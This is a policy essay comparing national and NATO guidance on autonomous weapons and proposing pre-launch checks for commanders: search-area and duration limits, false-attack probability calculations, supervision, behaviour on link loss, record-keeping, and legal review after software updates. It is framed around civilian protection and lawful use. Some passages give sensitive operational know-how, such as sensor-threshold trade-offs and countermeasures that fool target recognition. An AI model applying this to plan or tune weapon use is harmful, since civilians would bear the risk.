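According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the senior officer's job is to make sure the organisation has the right processes, policies and ways to escalate concerns. UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* reported that every major organisation had appointed one. A commander who doubts a weapon should therefore have a named person to ask. But this officer does not normally decide whether a particular strike should go ahead, so the commander still answers for the attack.

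At publication, the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles. It also put the practical guidance on ethical risk in a second part of JSP 936. *Supporting Resources*, a page for a tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory, states that this part was not available to the public. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it answers any of the officer's questions.

### Britain in 2025 and 2026

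The 2022 principles remain the foundation of British policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the new senior officers, presents JSP 936 as more detailed directions built on those principles. The ministry has since produced a handbook, the AIPH, for putting JSP 936 into practice. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the handbook as organised around the life of an AI system, with advice for developers, users and suppliers.

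The ministry has also sponsored research on how to work out what kind of human involvement a system needs. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* summarises that research and warns readers not to treat it as current or future policy. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

Political interest in military AI has grown in the meantime. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) observed in October that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions. A month later, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raised concerns about human control and criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. That failure matters for guidance as well as accountability, because the government counts investigation after an attack as part of human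 involvement, but commanders can learn little about a weapon's mistakes if nobody records whom it killed.

### Australia's system of control

In 2019 Australia submitted a paper on what it called a "system of control" to the Group of Governmental Experts, the delegations that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (Sanders, 2024) explains how the system works. Sanders is a legal researcher who served in the Australian Army as a signals officer and a legal officer.

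The system has nine stages. It begins with the government's strategic priorities and continues through testing, legal review, rules of engagement and targeting directives. An evaluation after the action informs the other stages. The idea is that people control a weapon through many decisions over its life, so control doesn't depend entirely on any single decision.

Sanders compares this with a soldier firing a rifle. Before the soldier pulls the trigger, a government has chosen to buy the rifle, engineers have checked that it works, lawyers have reviewed it, instructors have taught the soldier to use it and commanders have decided when he may fire. By the same reasoning, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out a lethal strike with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, if the earlier controls were good enough.

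Proportionality is an example of what "good enough" would involve. A target's military value changes with time, place and the state of the battle, and weighing it against civilian harm takes more than simple arithmetic. If an autonomous weapon cannot make that assessment adequately in some circumstances, its programmers or the people who deploy it should block strikes in them. The radar-hunting munition, for example, might have a no-strike boundary around the town that the officer cannot remove.

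Sanders thinks this framework is useful but sees two risks. The framework largely describes what modern armed forces already do, so they can adopt it without changing anything. It also spreads responsibility among so many people that each may assume somebody else has checked the law. She wants Australia to set a standard at each stage and decide which legal judgements it can never leave to a machine. Rules of engagement would also have to be more specific about permitted uses than they are for ordinary weapons.

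Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* records a submission in which the Law and Future of War Research Group called the defence department's AI policy "confused and convoluted" and asked who was responsible for it. The complaint predates Australia's current policy.

### Australia's three requirements

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), published in March, covers all military and administrative uses of AI, including weapons. It makes three requirements:

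- Lawfulness: the use of AI must comply with Australian law and the country's international obligations.
- Values-based principles: AI must be explainable, reliable and secure, its users must consider its effects on people, its designers must reduce unintended bias and harm, and an individual must be accountable for it.
- Proportionate controls: testing, training, oversight and other safeguards must match the risk.

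The main new role is the Accountable Officer, who is accountable for an AI capability at its current stage in the life cycle. The department gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples, so this person will often not be the commander in the field. When a new officer takes over, the outgoing one must document the transfer and explain the system's risks, limitations and controls to their successor. An officer who delegates authority down the chain of command remains accountable.

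The Accountable Officer must also ensure that each system has an appropriate "control model", a description of how people control it and how it interacts with users and other machines. The examples range from direct human oversight to "machine-machine teaming". The policy does not set a minimum level of human involvement for weapons or specify when a commander must be able to stop an attack.

Our officer could use this policy to ask for the Accountable Officer's name and the system's documented limitations. She could also insist on training, because the Accountable Officer must ensure that users are trained and supported in proportion to the risk. But the policy would give her little help in choosing a search area or deciding how close to the town is too close. It identifies the responsible official more clearly than JSP 936 does, but gives far less guidance on the conditions of use.

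### "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published an article by someone who claims to have "been in the room". The article argues that the March policy is correct in principle but sets no operational standard for a commander who receives a target recommendation from AI.

The article describes an imagined night shift in a coalition headquarters. At 2.47 a.m. an ally's AI model recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The Australian commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Nobody in the room has met the allied analysts who spent sixteen hours studying the target. The commander has no written procedure, so has to invent one, and starts by asking the legal officer whose standard applies. The strike goes well, but the article treats this as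 luck.

The commander in the scenario still approves the target, so the system is an AI decision-support system. A similar gap affects autonomous weapons and may be worse there, because nobody will have even ninety seconds to examine the particular target before the weapon attacks. The ally's engineers may also have built their own country's assumptions about acceptable risk into the software.

The article argues that when Australian commanders use an ally's tool, they in practice follow whatever standard the ally has built into it. Under British rules, the Responsible AI Senior Officer or that officer's delegates must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. That check should settle whose policy applies, though it would not settle every question a commander faces.

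The defence department's March policy covers everything from logistics to weapons, so it could not reasonably include a targeting procedure for each system. The Cove identifies the forces' doctrine on targeting and the law of armed conflict as the natural place for the missing standard. According to the article, the department is still reviewing its doctrine, so the author also drafted five procedures that units could try in the meantime.

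### NATO and its members

NATO adopted its principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and issued a revised AI strategy in July 2024. As The Cove quotes them, the principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and require clear human responsibility. They also cover lawfulness, traceability, reliability, bias and "governability", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

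These commitments are too general to give a commander much guidance on their own. They do not set a search time or area for a weapon or give a particular officer the authority to approve it. Members have to supply that detail through national policy, legal reviews and orders. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI, which could eventually give officers from different countries a common way to judge an ally's system. The board was still developing it when Britain issued JSP 936, and the ministry described technical and ethical interoperability with its partners as "a live discussion".

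The Netherlands supported meaningful human control well before Britain wrote the phrase into JSP 936. In 2015 two bodies that advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law recommended it as a condition for using autonomous weapons, and the government accepted their advice the following year. The advisers said people exercise this control in what they called the "wider loop", when they choose the type of target and the area, assess the likely harm and decide to deploy the weapon, even if nobody can stop the attack afterwards.

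Under the Dutch approach, the officer with the munition does most of her work before launch. She could release a weapon she cannot recall, provided she had first made a real assessment. In practice this is close to the British option of setting parameters in advance, although the Dutch phrase sounds stricter.

### France, Israel, China and Russia

In a 2021 opinion, France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous weapons, which could change their own mission or rules without approval from the chain of command. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions as long as people in command keep control of them. A French commander could conclude that a weapon must not change its own orders, but would need other instructions on how long or how far it may search.

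Israel's most detailed public explanation concerns decision-support software. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers and reported in April 2024 that Israeli forces in Gaza had relied heavily on targets proposed by a system called Lavender and had approved them very quickly. According to The Cove, the military said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that such tools were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". The military also called the report's figures baseless and said its critics misunderstood Israeli military directives.

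Those directives matter more to an Israeli officer than the public statement does. The Cove argues that even if the military's account is correct, its procedure was not documented well enough to withstand independent review. The dispute also shows the limits of promising that a person decides, because an officer can keep that promise by spending either twenty seconds on each target or an hour investigating it.

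In a 2018 paper for the Geneva discussions, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, have indiscriminate effects, and be able to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expected. A radar-hunting munition that its operator could switch off would not meet this definition, so the paper would give a commander almost no guidance on using one.

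Russia relies mainly on existing law. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* summarises a 2019 paper, apparently Russia's, that rejects indiscriminate or disproportionate use and attacks on civilians. The paper leaves the decision on whether and how to use an autonomous weapon to the person who plans the operation and develops the scenarios for its mission. This identifies whose judgement matters, but gives an officer no particular limits beyond the law she already had to follow.

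### The main policies compared

The table compares the policies that state most fully what they require, with the American directive included for reference.

| | Wording | Binding force | Named responsible person | Limits of use | Review cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binds the whole defence department | Senior officials approve most new autonomous weapons; combatant commanders must keep to the approved use | Attacks must stay within the time and area that the commander and operator intended | Yearly, under the White House's June 2026 order |
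| Britain | "Meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Compulsory across the ministry, but organisations may work towards compliance | Responsible AI Senior Officer in each main organisation | Each system needs limits, which may cover area, time or function; no figures | At least every two years |
| Australia | Human judgement and accountability are "central"; no set level of control | Applies to the defence department, the armed forces and the submarine agency | Accountable Officer for each stage of a system's life | None specific to autonomous weapons; the Accountable Officer ensures an appropriate control model | No fixed date; updates as technology and policy change |
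| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Shared principles that members apply through their own rules | Left to members | Left to members | Revised strategy issued in July 2024 |

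## What should guidance give a commander before a weapon is activated?

None of these policies settles whether the officer with the radar-hunting munition should release it near the town. Guidance for that decision would list questions in a sensible order and specify, for each one, who supplies the facts and which answers should make her refuse.

The ICRC's test requires a commander to judge the lawfulness of every possible strike before launch. It is a good starting point because it shows how much she has to settle. The ICRC describes two ways to fail it. She might send a weapon after a type of troop carrier when she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. Or she might activate the weapon without knowing what besides enemy vehicles could trigger it. The ICRC regards both attacks as indiscriminate, and the second presumably remains so even if the weapon happens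 to hit only the enemy.

Nobody can list every possible strike, but the ICRC expects users to predict a weapon's effects only "with a reasonable degree of certainty". In practice, an officer can meet this test only by setting limits that rule out enough possible strikes for her to judge the rest.

### Three attempts at practical guidance

Kuptel and Williams (2014) wrote the policy guidance in *Autonomy in Defence Systems* for the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), a programme of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. The guidance is for senior officials, so most of it concerns which systems to buy and how to regulate them. Its test for commanders is whether they were "reasonably justified" in using the system in that particular environment. Commanders must also fully understand how the system will respond to battlefield situations, which is a demanding standard for a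 weapon that adapts to its surroundings.

CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) is closer to what a commander needs. Robert Work, the former US deputy secretary of defense who wrote it, thought Directive 3000.09 did not sufficiently explain how a person's decision to use a weapon connects to what the weapon then does. His seven principles set duties for the whole chain of command, but they contain no figures or checklists.

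The most practical proposals are the five draft procedures that Matthew Jefferies published in The Cove in 2026. He wrote them for a military unit's targeting cell, including the words people should say before a strike. They cover targets that AI recommends to a commander, so they need some adaptation for a weapon that finds its own targets after activation.

Other writers also want guidance to cover the whole attack. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement throughout an engagement, and to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. The research organisation CNA (2018) concluded from recent military operations that control over the trigger pull alone would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended a "safety net" of good targeting practice, policy and testing. *"New" Challenges for Future C2*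 (2025), a paper on army command, points out that standard procedures already give commanders an acceptable, though not absolute, degree of control. New guidance can therefore build on orders and checks that officers know.

### Does the weapon's clearance cover this target and this place?

The officer first needs to know which targets and surroundings the reviewers approved the weapon for, and which tested conditions support that approval. If the attack near the town falls outside those limits, she should not proceed unless someone with the authority to do so extends the approval.

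A weapon's surroundings can affect the risk of a mistaken attack as much as its sensor does. CAPTOR, an American mine that entered service in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. CNAS considers the risk of a mistaken attack to have been extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A weapon that searches for targets on a road has none of these protections, however good its sensor.

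The intended target also affects the risk. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) compared a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert with a search for a command van near a highway junction. The van search would produce far more false attacks because more objects nearby look like the target. A single approval for "vehicles" would hide this difference. Guidance should list the combinations of target and setting for which a weapon may be used, and those for which there is no evidence.

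The commander also has to know roughly how the weapon recognises a target. The ICRC wants users to understand whether darkness, weather or enemy deception could affect the weapon's sensors. With the radar-hunting munition, the commander should ask what it would do if the enemy placed a decoy transmitter beside a school. Kuptel and Williams warn that engineers usually optimise the software for situations they have modelled and tested, and that this can make it less resilient in unexpected ones.

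### Which limits of use should apply?

Once the weapon has passed that check, the commander has to decide how much freedom to give it. According to CNAS, the US military has traditionally restricted autonomous weapons in two ways. Engineers load a library of approved target types, and the weapon attacks only targets that match it. Planners then limit where and how long the weapon can search.

These limits should depend partly on the age of the information about the target. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to the place where planners expected to find an enemy ship. If the ship was not there, the missile searched the area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. On land, a truck-mounted radar that left its last known position 15 minutes ago at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of that position,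 an area of about 314 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area would be four times as large. Fresher intelligence would let the officer set a much smaller search area without reducing her chance of finding the radar.

The Pentagon's Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small munition for finding mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres). It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because defence leaders worried that the risk of mistaken attacks was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer. CNAS notes that a data link could have allowed input from an operator, but would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

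Guidance should therefore set a maximum area and duration for each approved setting, and leave commanders free to set lower limits. It should also cap the number of strikes, as the ICRC recommends. The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a precedent, since it exempts from its ban weapons that contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions and meet other conditions.

Another setting, less visible to commanders, is how closely an object must match the target profile before the weapon attacks. Engineers or planners choose this threshold. If they set it low, the weapon will miss fewer real targets but attack more false ones. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculated the trade-off for one munition looking for one real target among many false ones. The threshold that gave the best chance of attacking the real target,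 53.5%, also gave a 31.8% chance of attacking a false one. When they capped the chance of a false attack at 20%, the chance of attacking the real target fell only to 48.3%. That looks like a worthwhile trade-off, though the exact figures depend on the sensor and scenario they assumed.

They also calculated how to vary the threshold during flight. Without a cap on false attacks, the weapon had the best chance of hitting the target if it became less selective as time ran out, which they called a "go for broke" tactic. In their example, varying the threshold improved the chance of attacking the real target by at most 3.4%. A commander should know whether her weapon becomes less selective over time, because the last few minutes of its search could be the most dangerous for civilians.

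### How much do area and time matter? An illustrative example

Suppose a weapon mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles it meets for targets, independently each time. It carries enough munitions to keep searching after each strike. A commander is considering two plans:

| | Larger search | Smaller search |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 100 km² | 20 km² |
| Duration | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Civilian vehicles met | 60 | 3 |
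| Expected mistaken attacks | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| Chance of at least one | About 70% | About 6% |

The expected number of mistakes is the number of vehicles multiplied by 2%. The weapon has a 98% chance of correctly ignoring each vehicle, so the chance that it ignores all 60 is 0.98 to the 60th power, or about 30%. The chance that it attacks at least one is therefore about 70%. With three vehicles, that chance is about 6%.

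The smaller plan has a fifth of the area and a quarter of the time, so the weapon meets a twentieth as many vehicles. This assumes that traffic is spread evenly over the area and the two hours. If the commander's 20 square kilometres contained the main road, the reduction would be smaller.

Jacques uses a more general version of this calculation. He multiplies the number of confusable objects per square kilometre by the chance that the weapon mistakes one for a target, which gives the rate of false attacks per square kilometre. The chance of avoiding any false attack then falls exponentially as the searched area grows. False attacks also make the weapon less effective militarily, because a munition that destroys itself on a civilian truck cannot attack anything else. In his example of one munition searching 50 square kilometres for one target, the chance of success fell rapidly once the rate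 exceeded one false attack per 100 square kilometres. The rate for the larger search in the table is slightly above that.

A serious drawback of the smaller search is that the weapon will also encounter only a twentieth as many targets, if enemy vehicles are spread over the area in the same way as civilian ones. The ratio of mistaken attacks to correct ones therefore stays the same. Twenty small searches would cover the same ground and time as the large one and produce the same 1.2 expected mistakes.

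The commander gains more if she has a reason for choosing those 20 square kilometres. She might have a recent sighting of the enemy there, or know that most civilians have left. Even without such information, separate searches let her check the situation before each launch and stop after the first mistake. Separate searches would be slower, though, and a mobile target could leave before she launches again.

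Loading only one munition would limit the weapon to one mistaken attack, but the chance of that attack would still be close to 70% unless the weapon found a real target first.

The 2% figure is probably the weakest part of the calculation, because it comes from test conditions. Different vehicles, dust, rain or enemy decoys could change it. If the rate rose to 10%, the smaller search would have a 27% chance of at least one mistake, and the larger one would produce six mistakes on average.

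The mistakes may also be linked. Suppose the weapon misidentifies one model of lorry 20% of the time and never misidentifies anything else. If that model makes up a tenth of ordinary traffic, the average error rate is still 2%. But if the search area contains a depot and all three vehicles are lorries of that model, the chance of at least one mistake is almost 49%.

Jacques shows that errors can also be linked across munitions. In his example, a munition attacks false targets 10% of the time on average, but some kinds of object trigger mistaken attacks more often than others. If one munition attacks a particular object by mistake, the chance that a second would attack it too rises to 14.5%. Commanders should therefore ask both how often errors occur and which objects cause them.

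### Who may approve the attack?

The commander cannot tell from the calculation whether a 6% chance of a mistake is acceptable. The ICRC wants a stricter limit than either plan sets, with a treaty confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present. Under its reading of existing law, the larger search would almost certainly be indiscriminate, because the commander expects at least one mistaken attack on a civilian vehicle. The smaller search is harder to classify because the ICRC has not given a percentage for "reasonably expected".

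CNAS doesn't give a figure either. Its principles require a responsible chain of human command to set out the objectives, methods, rules of engagement and limitations for every use of an autonomous weapon. In the threshold study, Kish and colleagues assumed that either the weapon's designer or the mission planner would set the maximum chance of a false attack. The chain of command has to answer for that decision, and it should not be treated as just another engineering setting, because it is a judgement about how much danger to civilians a military objective is worth.

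Guidance can require more senior approval as the risk rises. Kuptel and Williams suggested requiring higher authority for certain types of task, mainly to prevent misuse. The Cove drafted a similar rule for units, called the second pair of eyes. A second person must approve an AI-recommended strike if the estimated damage to civilians passes a set threshold or if an ally's system made the recommendation. Each unit would decide the threshold, the rank and role of the second approver, and how long the extra check may take.

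The same rule could apply before a commander activates an autonomous weapon. For instance, a battalion commander might be allowed to approve a search over empty country, while a search near a town would need approval from a brigade commander and a legal officer. Any use outside tested conditions should need more than a senior officer's approval, because that approval isn't evidence that the weapon will work.

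The second approver should also examine something different from what the first examines. Automation bias may lead two officers who look at the same screen to accept the same wrong output.

Jacques tested a mechanical version of the rule, in which a second munition had to confirm the first one's identification before both attacked. When he assumed one false attack for every 20 square kilometres, confirmation raised the chance of destroying the target from about 20% to 49%. When false attacks were a tenth as common, confirmation reduced the chance slightly, from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. These results assume the two munitions make mistakes independently, which his analysis suggests is optimistic. A second check, by a person or a machine, is most useful where false attacks are common and the checker has a different view of the target.

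### What must the commander know about civilians?

Somebody had to estimate that the weapon would meet 60 civilian vehicles. A comparable estimate for the officer near the town would cover the civilian radars in range and the people likely to be near each possible target. It would need to account for time as well as place, because a road that is empty at night may be crowded in the morning, and an evacuation order could send hundreds of cars along a route planners had marked as quiet.

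CNAS requires anyone who authorises or operates one of these weapons to have "sufficient information" about its expected performance, the target, the environment and the presence of noncombatants. The list is useful, but "sufficient" is as vague as "appropriate" is in Directive 3000.09. The ICRC is more exact about timing. Commanders must use information from all sources reasonably available to them, and keep collecting it until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. They must also give civilians effective advance warning of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it.

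Guidance could set an expiry time for the information a commander relies on. For a search near a busy road, a unit might require a view of the area from the last ten minutes, while a report from the previous day might be enough for a remote stretch of sea. The right interval depends on how quickly people can enter the area. If the weapon will search for longer than the information is likely to stay accurate, the commander should shorten the search or arrange to watch the area throughout.

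She also has to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which is more complicated when the weapon may strike several times. The ICRC would let her consider several radar strikes together if they all serve an attack on the same air-defence system. If the strikes are unrelated, she has to be able to justify each one separately, so the advantage of destroying a valuable radar on a hill cannot offset excessive civilian harm around an unimportant one in the town.

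If she can't obtain a reliable estimate, the test of every possible strike suggests that she should not release the munition, because she would be guessing about what she has to judge. She may still have an alternative, such as a weapon that an operator can aim at a single radar. Guidance should list such alternatives in advance, so that refusing one weapon does not automatically mean abandoning the mission.

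### Who watches, and who can stop it?

The ICRC and CNAS disagree most clearly about supervision. The ICRC wants every autonomous weapon to allow a person to supervise it, intervene and switch it off, to the maximum extent feasible. CNAS regards supervision as discretionary and argues that requiring it everywhere would be impractical.

CNAS supports its argument with the example of the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition selects a vehicle and attacks within seconds. Requiring a person to approve each attack would take 40 operators, who would hardly have time to look at the targets. CNAS also fears that such a rule would lead commanders to choose less accurate, unguided weapons.

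This objection is strong against supervising every munition, but weaker against supervising the whole attack. One person could watch the target area until the bomb releases its munitions and cancel the attack if a bus appears. A weapon that searches for two hours leaves much more time to intervene, and much more can change in that time. Kuptel and Williams recommend that designers always provide an option to adjust the level of human control to the situation and the risk, which would suit both cases.

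The guidance should name the person who will monitor the weapon, the information that person will see and the signs that require an immediate stop. It should also specify how long a stop command takes to work. If the command would take effect too late to prevent the first mistaken attack, as it may with Phalanx, the commander should assess that attack as if nobody were monitoring the weapon.

She also needs to know whether stopping the weapon creates another danger. Crews of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems can quickly take back control from automatic mode, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. But a crew that does so during a missile raid may be unable to respond fast enough. Guidance for such a system should explain when to return to automatic mode as well as when to leave it.

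### What happens when the link fails?

Jamming is common in war, so a commander should expect to lose the radio link to the weapon. She has to choose how the weapon will respond before launch, because it may not be able to receive new instructions afterwards. Depending on the design, it might return, circle for a few minutes while it tries to reconnect, destroy itself or keep searching for targets on its own.

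*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes weapons that choose the final target within limits people have already set from weapons that become autonomous only when communications fail. The first kind includes anti-ship missiles that select a vessel from a group. The second kind can be harder to recognise, because its operator normally approves every target and a commander may think of it as a remotely controlled drone until jamming makes it autonomous.

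The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive required that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its communications link, it could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. For example, it could finish an attack on a tank the operator had chosen, but could not start looking for another one.

If a weapon may continue searching alone, the officer must also apply the test to every strike it could make during that part of the mission. If the enemy is likely to cut off the operator, she can't justify a large search area by saying that the operator will supervise the weapon. The safe approach is to set the limits as though the link will fail soon after launch, and to treat any supervision after that as an extra precaution.

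The ICRC says a weapon that nobody can supervise should have an effective means of destroying or neutralising itself, with a backup that deactivates it. States adopted a similar idea in 1907, when they agreed that certain automatic naval mines must become harmless when their users lose control of them. For an airborne munition, the guidance would also have to state where it may come down, since a munition that stops searching over a town may still crash there.

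### What should the unit record and review?

Kuptel and Williams recommend that states consider building auditing and data retention into autonomous systems, partly to help show that they have complied with the law. The CNAS principles require an investigation after any unintended attack on noncombatants. Possible causes of such an attack include faulty design, poor training, bad intelligence and enemy interference, so investigators need records of the commander's decision as well as data from the weapon.

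The Cove's draft would also cover strikes that seemed to go well. After an AI-recommended strike, the unit would record the model, its confidence score, the evidence people used to check it and any warnings about its training data. A higher headquarters would collect these reviews from many units because it might notice faults too rare for one unit to see.

The record for an autonomous weapon should begin before launch. It should include the approved target types, the limits, the estimated number of civilians, when that estimate was made, and who approved the attack. The weapon should log what it detected, what it attacked and, if possible, what it rejected. Without the rejections, nobody can tell whether two mistakes came from 20 encounters with civilian vehicles or from 200.

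A record is also useful during an operation. Under the CNAS principles, commanders must take appropriate action if they obtain evidence that a weapon is not performing as expected. Guidance should define what counts as such evidence for each weapon. It might require commanders to suspend all further launches after one attack on a civilian object or a series of near misses. Otherwise the next commander may release the same type of munition before anyone has examined what went wrong.

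### Which steps fit into 90 seconds?

The 90-second limit in the imagined headquarters of The Cove's *The 90-Second War* is a useful planning exercise, but there is little evidence for the exact number. The article cites projections by defence analysts. According to an endnote, neither the Pentagon nor its Middle East command has publicly validated the figure. The article also gives a figure of less than 48 seconds for people to review each target at the start of the 2026 US campaign against Iran, apparently by dividing 12 hours among about 900 strikes. That would be the limit for one person reviewing the targets one at a time. Several teams working at once would have had longer, as would anyone who had studied the targets before the campaign began.

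In the last 90 seconds before activating a weapon, a commander has time only to check that earlier decisions and estimates still apply. Months earlier, testers and lawyers must decide whether to clear the weapon for use. Senior commanders should set the maximum limits and decide who may approve what before the operation begins. The unit then has to decide what happens if the link to the weapon is lost, estimate how many civilians are present, and agree on which signs mean an attack should stop. This work may take hours.

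The Cove proposes a short spoken exchange in which the operator states the AI's recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about the data. The commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. A similar exchange for an autonomous weapon could cover the target type, search area, duration, maximum number of strikes and what the weapon does if it loses its communications link. It would take perhaps 20 seconds and might catch a dangerous error, such as an operator entering a search area of 100 square kilometres when the commander had approved 20.

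The legal officer in The Cove's scenario has only 30 seconds, and the draft gives that officer five questions to ask. They need different wording when the weapon has not yet found a target:

| The Cove's question about a recommended strike | A version for an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|
| Can we identify this as a lawful target without relying on the AI? | Could anything except a lawful target trigger the weapon in this area? |
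| Is the expected harm to civilians proportionate? | Would it be proportionate for every strike the limits allow? |
| Where did the data come from, and do any warnings apply? | Do today's conditions match the tests, and has anything changed since? |
| Do our own rules of engagement authorise this strike, whatever our ally's standard? | Do they authorise this weapon, area and duration? |
| What would you ask if you had ten more seconds? | What would you check if you could delay the launch? |

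A legal officer could answer the fourth question in the adapted version almost immediately if the orders are clear. The first two depend on analysis done beforehand, so the officer can only confirm that it still holds. The last question can expose a doubt that did not come up earlier in the script. If the answer is that nobody has looked at the road since the previous evening, the commander should delay the launch if she can.

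Units can meet the second-authority rule within 90 seconds only if the second approver is already available and has seen the earlier analysis. If the approver needs a full briefing, the unit will miss its deadline or the check will become a formality. Units should therefore decide before the operation which kinds of attack need a second approver and include that person in the planning.

One of The Cove's drafts may be too permissive for autonomous weapons. Its "bias flag" marks recommendations that rely on something suspect, such as data of unknown origin or a recently changed model. The flag requires extra documentation and may trigger a later review, but it does not stop the strike. That is defensible when a commander can still examine the target. With an autonomous weapon, the commander may have no later chance to check, so a warning that conditions differ from those the weapon was tested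 in should normally stop the launch.

Guidance should also set a default for when a commander runs out of time to decide. The officer near the town should by default keep the munition on the ground, because she can usually attack the radar later. A ship's captain facing incoming missiles may lose the ship by waiting, so her superiors should decide in advance when she may switch on the automatic mode.

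## How can guidance keep pace with what the weapons can do?

When a commander runs her checks before launch, she assumes that her weapon is the same as the one the testers examined. That may stop being true within weeks. Engineers retrain the software that recognises targets, contractors fit new sensors, and the enemy changes what its vehicles look like. Any of these changes can alter what the weapon attacks, while her orders still describe an earlier version.

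*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, written by US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough for West Point's Lieber Institute, describes a scenario from a symposium in May 2025. Lawyers and technical experts imagined an enemy who put tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognised them as military objectives. New software could solve the problem, but troops might need it within hours, and the enemy would then try something else.

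Covering tanks in tyres mainly hurts the attacker, whose weapons fly past them. Retraining the weapons to recognise these tanks could hurt civilians, because the weapons might also attack a farm lorry carrying tyres. Troops will press for a fast update because they can see the missed tanks, but they may not learn that it endangers lorries until a weapon has hit one.

### When does an update need a new review?

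US rules treat testing, legal review and senior approval separately, and the tyre update could fare differently under each.

Under the Department of Defense directive, testers must recheck an autonomous weapon's safety features after a software change. They must also look for new "operating states", such as a new search mode, and test each one. If an update changes how the weapon moves from one state to another, they may have to repeat the operational tests on the whole system. The directive sets no minimum number of trials.

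It is less clear whether the update needs a new legal review. Under Army policy, the original legal opinion becomes invalid if a modification substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The updated weapon still targets tanks, so the opinion might still be valid. Senior officials might need to approve the weapon again, however, because under the directive, changes to algorithms or expected enemy countermeasures can require new approval, and the tyre update involves both.

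Lawyers have proposed several thresholds for repeating the legal review. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, would require it after a material change. Modifying defensive cyber software to pursue the enemy into the enemy's own networks would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. He rejects continuous review throughout a weapon's life, which Australia's guide to weapons reviews favours for autonomous weapons. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), borrow a similar test from cyber warfare, under which minor changes that don't alter a tool's operational effects need no new review.

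These tests are sensible, but the size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect. A few hundred new training images might change which lorries a weapon attacks, while a complete rewrite of its navigation code might not. Since usually nobody can tell without testing, it would make sense to test after every change to the software or sensors, and to have lawyers review the weapon if it now attacks different objects or makes mistakes in different conditions.

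The Cove proposes a simpler rule for AI decision-support systems, under which updating, retraining or replacing the underlying model would trigger another legal review. A unit could easily apply that rule, but reviewers would soon fall behind if every change required a full review.

In the US Army, one central office conducts most legal reviews, and McKee and Colclough doubt that it can keep up with innovation at the front. They suggest three remedies. Lawyers in the field could write preliminary reviews for headquarters to approve later. Headquarters could review the basic weapon and let lawyers in each theatre review modifications. Or a board could fast-track urgent cases, using AI to help rank them.

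The second remedy looks the most promising, because headquarters could set the boundaries in peacetime and leave local lawyers to check that an update stays within them. Germany already reviews cyber tools while planning particular operations. But Buchan warns that commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to review AI on the battlefield, and may not be able to reach anyone who has it. They would need test results in a form they could use.

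Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force describes a "functional review" in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). Lawyers and technical experts assess whether the targeting software can do its job lawfully, using scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. They may find that it can in some scenarios but not in others. After an update, a unit's lawyers could ask testers to rerun the same scenarios. Copeland also wants a later "governance stage" to monitor whether the weapon remains lawful in service. Australia added the functional review to its guide and planned to try it for 12 to 24 months.

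The legal basis for these later reviews is debatable, since Article 36 covers "new" weapons and the period before their use. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) find a better basis in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. That duty also binds the United States and continues after a weapon enters service.

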